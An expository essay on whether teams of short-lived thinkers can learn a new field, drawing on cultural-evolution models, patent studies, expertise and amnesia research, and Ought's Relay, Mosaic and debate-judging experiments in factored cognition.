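If notes keep 10% of what their writer reached, the first thinker, who has no notes to read, asks 60 questions and reaches about 304. The second inherits 30 and reaches about 531, and the third reaches 927. After about 170 more episodes, the chain passes the person who asked a million questions. If notes keep only 5%, the second thinker reaches about 266, which is less than it would have reached without reading them.

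The notes in the chain can keep as little as 6% only because every thinker multiplies progress by seventeen. If each life added only 18%, the notes would have to keep about 85%. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which model how big brains and learning from others evolve together, knowledge builds up over a wide range of conditions only when learners copy with a fidelity above 0.85. That requirement rises to nearly 100% when the simulated population starts out learning mostly by individual trial and error. These thresholds don't measure the same thing as the chain's, since natural selection plays no part in the chain.

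The extension also assumed that reading always takes half an hour. As the notes grow, reading will probably take longer, and the notes then have to be better because there is less time to make up what they lose:

| Minutes spent reading | Questions left | Progress multiplies by | Share the notes must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 17.4 | 6% |
| 45 | 15 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 54 | 6 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

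Only perfect notes would let the chain keep growing until reading filled the whole hour. If the notes keep 10%, the chain stops growing once reading takes 36 minutes, however many episodes follow.

The model also assumes that c stays at 0.1, meaning that someone who has read about the earlier work asks questions as good as those of someone who did it. If c is only 0.05 for readers, the threshold with 30 minutes of reading rises from 6% to 23%. The model treats progress as a single number, so notes that keep 10% of it always keep a usable tenth. Real notes may keep only two of the three concepts that the next step needs, which would not help with that step at all.

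### Rising costs in models of cultural evolution

Some models of how human culture accumulates depend on the same question about reading time. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* explains that many of them assume people learn from others at a rate proportional to how much they have left to learn. Someone with twice as much to learn then learns twice as fast, so half an hour transfers the same share of a thick book as of a thin one. The chain above can grow for ever only if this is true. According to the article, there is no reason why the assumption should be true in general.

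In Mesoudi's (2011) *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, each simulated person has a limited amount of effort for life, 1,000 units in the main version, and learns a series of items that build on one another. Copying an item from the previous generation takes 5 units. Trying to invent the next one takes 10, and about half the attempts fail. A person who copies 200 items has no effort left, so the series can never grow longer than that. As with the alchemists, knowledge rises and then levels off. The limit is higher when people have more effort available and lower when copying takes more effort.

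Each item had 100 possible versions, some much better than others, and adding people helped only until the population was large enough for somebody to find the best one. This took about 100 people when learners took the best version of each item from anyone in the previous generation. When they copied everything from the single most successful person, it took about 1,000, and the final level was lower because they also copied that person's mistakes. Nobody in the model could improve an early item once later ones depended on it. A team working from one impressive set of notes could have the same trouble.

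Mesoudi also modelled copying and inventing as taking less effort as knowledge grew, as might happen with printing or better instruments. Knowledge then grew slowly at first, took off, and levelled off at a much higher point. It still levelled off because he assumed learning always takes some effort. He acknowledges that the people in his model all follow a single line of knowledge, whereas real inventors often combine ideas from different lines.

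His evidence that people have to learn a field in the order it was discovered comes mainly from mathematics. British children learn basic arithmetic, which dates from about 2000 BC, at ages 5 to 7, and calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century, at 16 to 18. In his survey, master's students learned nothing discovered after about 1900. A copy of an educated adult starts partway through this sequence, so how much catching up it has to do depends on how far the new field is from what that adult already knows.

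Even when each life is limited, one long life is not always better. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated learners who explore a network of 60 points for rewards, with the largest rewards hardest to reach. Each learner spends some rounds of its life following its predecessor's route and the rest exploring. When a life lasted ten rounds, learners who explored alone earned an average of 3.43 out of a possible 36. Chains with one to three rounds of teaching did hardly any better after 7,000 generations. Chains with more teaching did better, and those with nine rounds of teaching did best. When a life lasted 5,000 rounds, long teaching was harmful because it left less time to explore.

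An immortal learner with the same total number of rounds improved much faster at first, but chains with enough teaching overtook it when lives were 10 or 100 rounds long. This is encouraging for short-lived thinkers, but the simulated teaching is closer to practice than to notes. The pupil follows the route repeatedly, each time changing the values it has stored for each move. After one repetition of a five-step route, fewer than 6% of pupils reached the goal on their next try.

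In all these models, people can copy what others know but have limited time to do it. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) makes copying as easy as possible. Researchers in the model stand on a ladder of knowledge and act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When they act, those at the front climb one rung, while those behind jump straight to the front, however far back they were.

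The first person to reach a new rung is alone there. Each action by someone behind brings one more person up, so the next action is slightly more likely to come from someone at the front. With N researchers, the chance that n actions pass without an advance is about exp(−n²/2N), so an advance typically takes on the order of √N actions. The front therefore moves at about √(2N/π) rungs per unit of time. That is 8 rungs for the 101 thinkers in one step of Ought's amplification and 80 for the 10,101 thinkers in two steps, where fewer than one action in a hundred advances the front. A hundred times as many people make progress only ten times as fast, even though everyone knows who is ahead and learns from them in a single action. When researchers don't know who is ahead and copy someone at random, the speed of progress has an upper limit, however large the community is.

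These results concern the speed of progress. Unlike the alchemists, the researchers in Nunn and colleagues' model never reach a final rung. No step on the model's ladder requires several ideas at once. Nunn and colleagues mention discoveries that draw on more than one domain as a complication for later work.

These models can't be used to determine whether a team could learn quantum physics in 15-minute episodes, because they are based on assumptions about how long learning takes, not measurements from any field. But they can be used to rule out some remedies. If the time needed to catch up keeps growing with the field, adding workers or episodes will not remove the limit. The team needs better texts, or a way to divide the field so that nobody has to learn all of it.

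### What inventors do as their fields get deeper

Human inventors have used division a great deal. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) examined 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. He reasoned that inventors with more and more to learn can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and that narrow specialists will have to work in teams. He found evidence of all three changes. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

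The comparison between fields is more useful here. Jones measured a field's depth by counting the earlier patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Deeper fields had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in deep fields did not start later. In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first invention was about 29. Jones's explanation is that people choose careers partly by pay, so no field can require much more study than the others unless it also pays more. On this account, people in deeper fields specialise more narrowly instead of studying for much longer.

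So when training time is more or less fixed, people cope with a deeper field by learning a smaller part of it, as factored cognition requires. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and by one account Federico Faggin may have been the only person in the world who did. The example also shows a risk of specializing, since the team would have been stuck without someone who had Faggin's knowledge.

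The inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. He also could not see patents from before 1975, so he counted a patent as an inventor's first only if the inventor was aged 25 to 35 and first appeared in the data after 1985. The trends alone also don't prove that catching up causes slower progress. The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* lists other possible causes, including badly organised scientific institutions and growing obstacles to turning ideas into products.

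*Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that research teams with a high proportion of first-time authors tended to produce more disruptive papers, whatever their size. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. This is a correlation, and such teams may choose different problems, but it is evidence against the alchemists' rule that nobody can add anything before learning everything.

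A beginner in that sense has usually had years of training, and so has an inventor of 29. Specialisation lets them skip most of the neighbouring fields, but each still has years to learn one part of their own field. A team of short-lived thinkers would have to divide the field into parts that one member can learn in minutes or hours.

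## Laboratory studies of human experts and of people with amnesia

An inventor who files a first patent at 29 has studied for years, and this has changed his brain in ways that a newcomer with the same books can't match. Some of what he has gained is information that a book can hold at least as well. To find out what else practice builds, psychologists have mostly compared people who have practised for years with people who haven't, on skills that are easy to measure, such as chess.

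### What a chess master takes in at a glance

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer. But good moves come to mind for masters, while weaker players spend much of their time analysing bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds, then tried to set it up on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on his first try, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had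 with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising arrangements he had seen many times before, not from a better memory in general.

A chunk is a familiar pattern of this kind, which an expert handles as one unit in working memory (the few things a person can keep in mind at once). Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing when players placed each piece. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another or stand side by side, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than by chance. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, which Chase and Simon had not expected and could not fully explain.

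Three players is a very small sample, but other researchers have repeated the main result many times, in chess and other fields. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews an experiment in which the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a short program but only six when the lines were scrambled. Later chess experiments did find that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak ones, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear even on a random board.

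The usual estimate is that a master has about 50,000 chunks. It rests partly on computer simulations and may be far off. But if it is roughly right, the patterns would be easy to store in writing, since at one line each and fifty lines to a page they would fill a thousand pages.

Using the book would be much harder. A reader who spent two seconds on each line would need 28 hours to check one position against all of it. A team could give each line to a different copy and show every copy the board at the same time. Three steps of Ought's amplification supply about a million workers, which is enough to check twenty positions this way, but a master considers a new position for every move he imagines.

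It also isn't clear who could write the book. Chase and Simon had to infer the chunks from players' pauses, because players recognise chunks too fast to describe them and probably have no conscious access to the process. A team could try to compile the patterns from game records, but it would first have to decide which features of a position make a pattern.

The written substitute looks much more practical in a simpler game, gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. Chase and Ericsson describe a study in which a group learned the game over five weeks. At first they reasoned through each line of play, but gradually they came to look for patterns from which they already knew how to win. The patterns were simple, and the hard part was the length of the winning sequences, one of which took 11 moves from a harmless-looking group of four stones. A page or two of diagrams could hold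 much of this knowledge, and a newcomer could compare them with the board one by one.

### From seven digits to eighty

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) studied a skill from the start of practice, whereas chess masters have usually practised for years before a psychologist meets them. They read random digits to a college student at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. He began with an about average span of seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, and he later reached 82.

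The student was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He used ages and dates for digits that could not be times. To keep the groups in order, he decided before each trial how to arrange them, at first in a simple row and later in groups of groups.

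After three months of this, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six consonants (Chase and Ericsson, 1979). His short-term memory capacity had apparently not changed. He had learned to associate digits, and only digits, with things he already knew.

Anyone with a pencil can record eighty digits without practice, so writing completely replaces this feat. It is still useful evidence because the researchers followed the practice hour by hour and then tried to teach the method to others, so we can see roughly how much of the skill a person can get by being told.

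Instruction helped. The researchers taught the student's system to another runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where the student had been at that stage. After 286 sessions his best span was 68 digits, and he showed no sign of having reached a limit. A woman who worked without the system invented her own codes, based on dates and times of day, but never thought of arranging the groups in advance. Her span stopped rising at about 18 digits, and she quit after about a hundred hours.

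But the runner who had the instructions still needed hours of practice. The first student's system was essentially complete after 100 hours, which left him little new to write down, yet his span was still rising at 250 hours. Chase and Ericsson think he was making and recalling the associations faster, though they admit they have little direct evidence for this.

Those 230 hours of practice would be divided among 460 thinkers who each live for half an hour, and no thinker's brain would retain the gains from earlier thinkers' practice. Each could improve the notes, and the last might inherit a better account of the system than the student could have given in his first month. But the last thinker would still be hearing digits at one per second for the first time. He would probably beat the usual span of seven, since the student's span jumped soon after he thought of using running times, but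 he seems very unlikely to get anywhere near 79.

The notes would also be useless to many readers. Because the student was a runner, he had dozens of categories for mile times alone, such as near-record times and good times for a workout. The note "treat the digits as running times" works only for someone with similar knowledge. Every copy in a team has the same education, so they can all use a note that relies on it, but a note that relies on something the writer learned during his own half hour may be useless to the others.

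### The dispute over deliberate practice

Musicians practise for far longer than the digit student's 230 hours. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) reports a study of 30 violin students in Berlin, who estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the instrument. By the age of 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, could largely account for differences in how well people play.

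Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested that conclusion by combining 88 studies of more than 11,000 people. They calculated the share of the variance in performance that practice explains. If the share were 100%, one could work out everyone's level from their hours alone, and if it were zero, the hours would be no guide at all. The figures below are the corrected ones, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*:

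| Field | Share of variance that practice explains |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All together | 14% |

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. Their strict definition requires a qualified teacher who sets the learner individual goals, immediate feedback, and repeated attempts. They also accepted serious practice without a teacher, but excluded studies that counted activities such as competitions or ordinary work. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had previously cited some of the rejected studies, including his own, as evidence for deliberate practice.

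Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, this time with interviewers who did not know which group a student belonged to. Practice hours no longer rose with each level of skill, although practice still had a substantial effect. Practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the differences than practice alone did, which weakens the case for the strict definition.

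The critics seem to be right, at least in rejecting the original claim that practice accounts for most of the differences between experts. But the argument is about why some people end up better than others. If a hundred people each practised the violin for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even though none of them could play without it. Hambrick and colleagues say that nobody disputes the need for training, or that it can bring about massive improvements.

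A team of copies depends on this undisputed part. The copies all start with the same talents, so the team needs to know how much one person gains from practice and whether writing can supply the same gain. Differences between people matter mainly when someone chooses whom to copy. In a study of chess players in Buenos Aires that Hambrick and colleagues discuss, players needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to become masters. The lower figure equals more than 6,000 half-hour lives.

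For the same reason, the 5% for education and 1% for professions don't mean that doctors or engineers could do without their training, so they shouldn't reassure a team that wants to learn a science. A slightly more hopeful sign is that Macnamara et al. found practice explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. Practice may help most where the same situations recur, and research often involves situations that nobody has met before. But this finding also comes from comparing people, and it may have other explanations.

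### How much good teaching saves

The violinists and chess players were working towards the top of their fields. A team might only want to solve ordinary problems in a new field, and good teaching can save a lot of time in learning to do that.

Some of the best evidence comes from worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students practise algebra by solving problems, while others spent part of the time studying solutions. Those who studied solutions needed less time to practise and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. Two years later Xinming Zhu and Herbert Simon reported that Chinese pupils taught mainly through examples had finished a three-year mathematics course in two years.

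This is encouraging because worked examples are text, and one copy can write them for all the others. But the Chinese pupils still took two years, and they kept what they learned from each example when they moved on to the next. A copy with half an hour might study three or four examples before starting its own task.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, measured how much is left to learn after ordinary teaching. They used records of more than a million answers that students gave in tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. After lectures and reading, the typical student got about 65% of questions right at the first attempt. The researchers then modelled how the chance of a correct answer, p, improves with practice on a particular skill. Leaving out adjustments for the difficulty of each skill, their model is

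log(p / (1 − p)) = s + r × n,

where s is the student's starting level, r is the student's rate of learning and n is the number of earlier opportunities to practise that skill. For a typical student, r was about 0.09, so each opportunity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 1.09. Reaching 80% took about seven opportunities. Students with a low starting level (a quarter of the way up the class) needed about 13, and those with a high one (three quarters of the way up) needed about four. The rate of learning seemed to vary much less. A similar comparison between slower and faster learners gave eight opportunities against seven.

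A replication with more than 15,000 students, *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, supported the claim that people learn at similar rates. But Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found that this result depends heavily on which answers are included. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated variation in learning rates typically more than doubled. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners record fewer attempts than slow ones. The average rate also changed, so seven opportunities is only a rough guide. Estimates of how much students' initial knowledge varied were much more stable.

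Seven opportunities is a surprisingly small number for a team. If an exercise takes two minutes (an invented figure), a copy could practise one skill for 14 minutes and spend the rest of its half hour using it. A course with 200 such skills would need 1,400 exercises, or about 47 hours, but a copy has to practise only the skill that its own task requires. The team would train its members on demand, and each copy's training would be lost when it stopped.

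Asking seven fresh copies the same question and taking the majority answer can also raise accuracy from 65% to 80%, without any practice. This assumes that each copy has a 65% chance of being right and that the copies make their mistakes independently. Seven unpractised copies would then do as well as one student who has practised seven times.

But copies of one person will not make their mistakes independently. If the textbook leaves that person with a wrong idea, all seven copies will probably have it and vote for it. A student who gets feedback on each exercise has a chance to notice that the idea is wrong. So the team would still need answers to check against, as it did when it tried to learn from its own results.

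Practising on demand also requires someone to know which skill a problem needs. Students can usually tell with a textbook exercise because it comes at the end of the chapter that explains how to solve it, but they don't have that clue with a new problem.

### Remembering to look something up

A chunk and a note can hold the same information, but a chunk comes to mind without a deliberate search. When an experienced player sees a gap in the pawns around a king, he thinks of an attack even if he wasn't looking for one. A written note about such gaps helps only if someone thinks to look it up, and people are least likely to do that when they haven't noticed anything unusual.

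In an online discussion of factored cognition, one commenter compared an expert's understanding to a person who sits quietly in a team meeting and speaks up only when somebody proposes an idea that she tried last week without success. The commenter thinks that a brain contains millions of small pieces of knowledge that work this way. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because other pieces of knowledge come to mind when an exception turns up, such as a line that contains a file path. But in factored cognition, a worker comes to the meeting, presents a report and leaves, so the worker can't bring the report up again if it becomes relevant an hour later.

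As a result, the commenter was only cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition. The writer who started the discussion agreed that this was a problem but thought it might be solvable.

Experiments suggest that people often fail to use even information they have just read. In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of the students had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of these students solved the puzzle, compared with about 10% of those who had not read the story. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, the figure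 rose to about 75%. So most of the students could use the story, but fewer than half of those did so without the hint. A worker in a team has a harder task, because he must find the relevant text among thousands that he has never read.

Software can search for notes that resemble the problem in hand, so nobody needs to know what the right note is called. But beginners may describe the problem in the wrong terms. In 1981, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked people to sort physics problems into groups. Beginners tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or sloping surfaces, while experts grouped them by the principle that solves them, such as the conservation of energy. A beginner who searches for notes on sloping surfaces may miss the one he needs because it is about a spring.

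What people notice also depends on what they think they are looking at. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment with gomoku and go, which use the same board and stones. Players saw the same arrangement twice, with the board turned and the colours swapped so that they wouldn't realise it. Those who thought it came from go recalled nearly twice as many patterns that matter in go as patterns that matter in gomoku, and the reverse happened when they thought it came from gomoku. A worker who receives a subquestion sees the problem as the asker has described it. If the asker has mistaken what kind of problem it is, the worker may not think of the right knowledge even if they have it.

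A team could assign a worker to each note and show all of them every new step, so that anyone whose note applied could say so. With a thousand notes and a thousand steps, this takes a million checks, which would use up an entire three-step amplification. It would work for a note with an obvious trigger, such as "if the code contains a file location, test it on Windows", but a checklist would do the same job with less work. It would work much less well for a note whose writer felt that an argument resembled one that had failed before, but could not say how. The worker assigned that note would have to recognize the resemblance, which might take practice the worker lacks.

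A trained radiologist who sees only one dot of an image at a time has the opposite problem, since she has the skill but not the picture she needs to use it. The two problems occur together when a team splits a task very finely. No single worker then sees enough of the situation to recognise it, even if some would have known what to do.

### Skill without recollection

Short-lived thinkers can be compared to people with amnesia, the most famous of whom, Henry Molaison, did learn new skills. In 1953, when Molaison was 27 and had severe epilepsy, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he could form hardly any lasting memories of new events.

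The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. This is awkward at first because some movements appear to go the wrong way. He made ten attempts on each of three days. He started each new day about as well as he had finished the last one, and by the third day he was making few mistakes, though he had no memory of having done the task before.

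In the 1980s Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving tried to teach computer terms to people with damaged memories, a task closer to learning a field than tracing a star is. They used a method called vanishing cues. A computer showed a definition, such as "a repeated portion of a program", and as many letters of the answer (LOOP) as the patient needed to produce it. On later rounds it gave fewer letters, until the patient could produce the whole word without any. The patients learned the terms and still knew them six weeks later. In a further study, four patients learned to write, edit and run simple programs and save them on a disk.

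However, they learned much more slowly than people with normal memories, and what they learned was rigid. If the researchers reworded a definition or asked a general question about what the patients had been doing, the patients often could not answer. Glisky and Schacter later trained a woman with severe amnesia for a real data-entry job that involved about 250 separate facts, symbols and rules. She succeeded, but the training matched the details of the job very closely.

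In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was damaged at birth or during childhood. The three could not reliably remember what had happened earlier in the day. Yet they had all gone to ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and picked up general knowledge within or near the normal range. It seems a person can learn a good deal of a school curriculum with very little memory of the lessons.

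The patients' learning doesn't show that short-lived thinkers could do the same, because the patients lost the ability to recollect but their brains still changed slowly with practice. A short-lived thinker has notes, which can partly replace recollection, but it loses every change in the brain when the episode ends. H.M. could draw the star even though he could not have told anyone what he had done the day before, whereas a short-lived thinker must draw it for the first time even after reading exactly what an earlier copy did.

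The amnesia studies show that a skill is distinct from a record of the events that produced it. H.M. improved without such a record, so what he gained was stored elsewhere. A team whose notes accurately describe each episode may therefore still leave out the most useful result of its work. The studies also give some reason to value notes. Glisky's patients had trouble when a question took an unfamiliar form, and they may have lacked explicit information, which people can restate and combine with other things they know.

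But the studies can't tell us whether notes are enough without slow changes in the brain, because none of these patients lacked the slow changes. People with Parkinson's disease are a somewhat closer comparison. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire asked volunteers to predict rain or sunshine from combinations of cards, each of which was linked to the weather only by a probability. The volunteers learned from being told after every guess whether they had been right. Patients with amnesia improved about as fast as healthy people over the first 50 guesses, but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session well and hardly improved. Recollecting the training was not enough to make them good at the task. (The Parkinson's patients had lost only one kind of gradual learning, and they had no notes.)

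Players could have done very well, though, if they had kept written notes. The game has only 14 combinations of cards, so one person could record how often rain followed each combination, and a newcomer could use that table to make good predictions at once. A chess team couldn't keep such a table for whole positions, because nearly every middle-game position is new. The team would have to know which parts of a position to count, and a master learns that without being able to say how.

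## Experiments in which people hand unfinished work to strangers

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested a chain of short-lived thinkers with real people. In its Relay game, which Ben Goldhaber ran, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed it to another programmer who had seen none of the earlier work. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer.

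The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. The site checks answers automatically. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone, and expected relays to be much slower.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Shortly before the end, at about 47 hours, Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem. The average problem received about 70 minutes of work, which might have been enough for one person to solve it.

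The relay may have worked better than these figures suggest. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns, and some players could not have solved such puzzles alone either.

### Why one chain finished and another did not

One of the four successes was Prize Strings, which the players solved in only three turns by building on one another's work. In this puzzle, a school gives a prize to any child who is late no more than once and never absent three days in a row. The players had to count how many different attendance records over 30 days would win.

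This puzzle is easy to pass on because a program can solve it with very little information about past days. How a record can be extended by a day depends only on whether the child has been late yet and how many days the child has just missed in a row (none, one or two). That makes six kinds of record, so the program can keep a running total for each and update the totals day by day. A player can explain this in a few lines. The puzzle's description also gives the answer for four days (43 of the 81 possible records win), so the next player can check the program before trusting it.

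Two other chains made good progress. In one, seven people improved a largely mathematical solution to a puzzle called Empty Chairs but did not finish it. In the other, on A Scoop of Blancmange, whose solution is an area to eight decimal places, the answer after 13 turns was wrong only in the last place.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent a total of nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. The puzzle is to count the numbers below 10^40 that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players made a lot of progress. Their program had to record which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to their failure to solve the puzzle.

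A simple test might have exposed the bug. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, because the rising version starts with a zero. The faulty program would presumably have missed that number, since the 9 appears only at the start. But a player who ran this test would still have had to find the bad line, which required understanding both the puzzle and a long program written by strangers. Someone working alone would have had hours to get to know the program.

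### What players learned about notes

The players soon developed habits for dealing with a growing document. They used square brackets and crossed-out text to show later players what to read and what to ignore. When the notes on one puzzle about prime numbers became a mess, some players spent their turns tidying them and writing down clear next steps. Ought found it helpful when players restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for the parts they had finished, and kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to start.

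One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. In the simple chain model above, progress stops when reading fills a thinker's life. Some Relay players reached that point on puzzles that one person could probably have solved in an hour and a half.

The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, separate job. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. This is factored cognition as its supporters imagine it, although an earlier player first had to work out that the puzzle needed the test.

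Finding the key idea can be the hard part. The person who proposed the game gave the example of a puzzle about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes. He didn't expect to get far in ten minutes but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. Players would benefit a great deal from one sentence explaining that two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their sorted digits are the same. A competent programmer who was given that sentence could probably finish within a turn or two, but otherwise each new player has ten minutes to think of the idea.

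One reader of the results, reminded of the editors in Scott Alexander's story about alchemists, suggested that every few turns a player should only organise the notes. The player who had described the ten-page document replied that people had written down the same plan during at least one relay. Ought did not test whether a regular editor would have enabled players to solve the puzzles they had left unsolved.

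People usually needed several attempts to get a feel for the game. They had to learn to leave the next player in a better position instead of getting as far as possible themselves. They could learn this because they remembered their earlier turns, which a true short-lived copy would not. Ought could address this by training the person to write good notes before copying him, since that skill is useful in any field, but it couldn't train him in a field that nobody knows yet.

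Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on this kind of puzzle than a person working alone. It did not claim to have measured the difference. Nobody had comparable programmers solve the same puzzles alone under the same conditions. Most of the relays failed, so nobody knows how long they would have taken to succeed, and practised teams might have done better. Goldhaber later said that the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and that he could conclude little about the larger question.

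Relay's players also had less to learn than people new to a field would. They were all programmers, so they needed good notes to take over an unfinished task, but not a textbook to teach them programming. Their trouble with familiar material is a bad sign for teams that would also have to explain new ideas to each successor.

### Trees of readers in Mosaic

Ought tested trees with another web app, Mosaic. A participant saw one question at a time, without the rest of the tree, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others. In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations joined each of seven one-hour online sessions. In six of them, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each visit to a question.

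Ought estimated that questions one person can answer in five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The groups therefore finished only a few, though Ought thought they could have answered many or all of the questions with more time. It found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of the problem. That seems right, since the participants could already read the ordinary English of an SAT passage and had to divide up the text without learning new ideas from it.

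The 90-second limit made people in the sessions frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. The sessions also led Ought to introduce "oracles", people with unlimited time and the full background, who directly answered subquestions that a tree could obviously handle. The other participants could then work on the parts where splitting might fail.

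In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to complete tasks in pieces and had them judge finished answers in pieces instead. Ought explains in *What we do and why* (2019) that any task complex enough to be interesting had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

In the new game, a judge had to decide which of two people was describing a music review honestly. Both had read the review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Each question also got two competing answers, and another judge had to choose between them. Neither side could make up quotations from the review.

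These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without producing a final answer. Ought then had the two sides agree to explore a single path through the tree and concede the rest.

Ought (2020) reported more encouraging results. Judges did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they did not break arguments down. Judges who checked arguments through one or two levels of supporting steps did better than chance across a range of settings. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgments.

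These games provide some evidence that people with little context can check the work of someone who knows more. They provide much weaker evidence that people can acquire that knowledge, because somebody else had already read the review.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways to split up questions just by trying to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for that game and for music reviews. Ought decided that a few people needed to work on strategies for long stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped. So even the skill of dividing problems seemed to need sustained thought, which a short-lived worker can't give it. Long-lived people could develop methods once and write them down for everyone else, but then the team would depend on how well those methods suited a field that the people who developed them had never seen.

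### The hardest exercise in a textbook

Ought had a more demanding test in mind from the start. In a 2018 presentation, it considered a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point, a normal reader has solved many easier problems and built up ideas and habits. A team whose members have at most 15 minutes each would have to write all of this down. The hardest version of the test was to solve the book's most difficult exercise using people who had little time and had not read the book.

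The speaker admitted it wasn't clear how to do this. He suggested workers might first turn the relevant chapters into a network of statements with exact meanings, so that others could ask whether one statement follows from another. He compared this to early AI research, which tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules and largely failed. He thought Ought had an advantage because it could design procedures far too large to run and later train a model to imitate their results.

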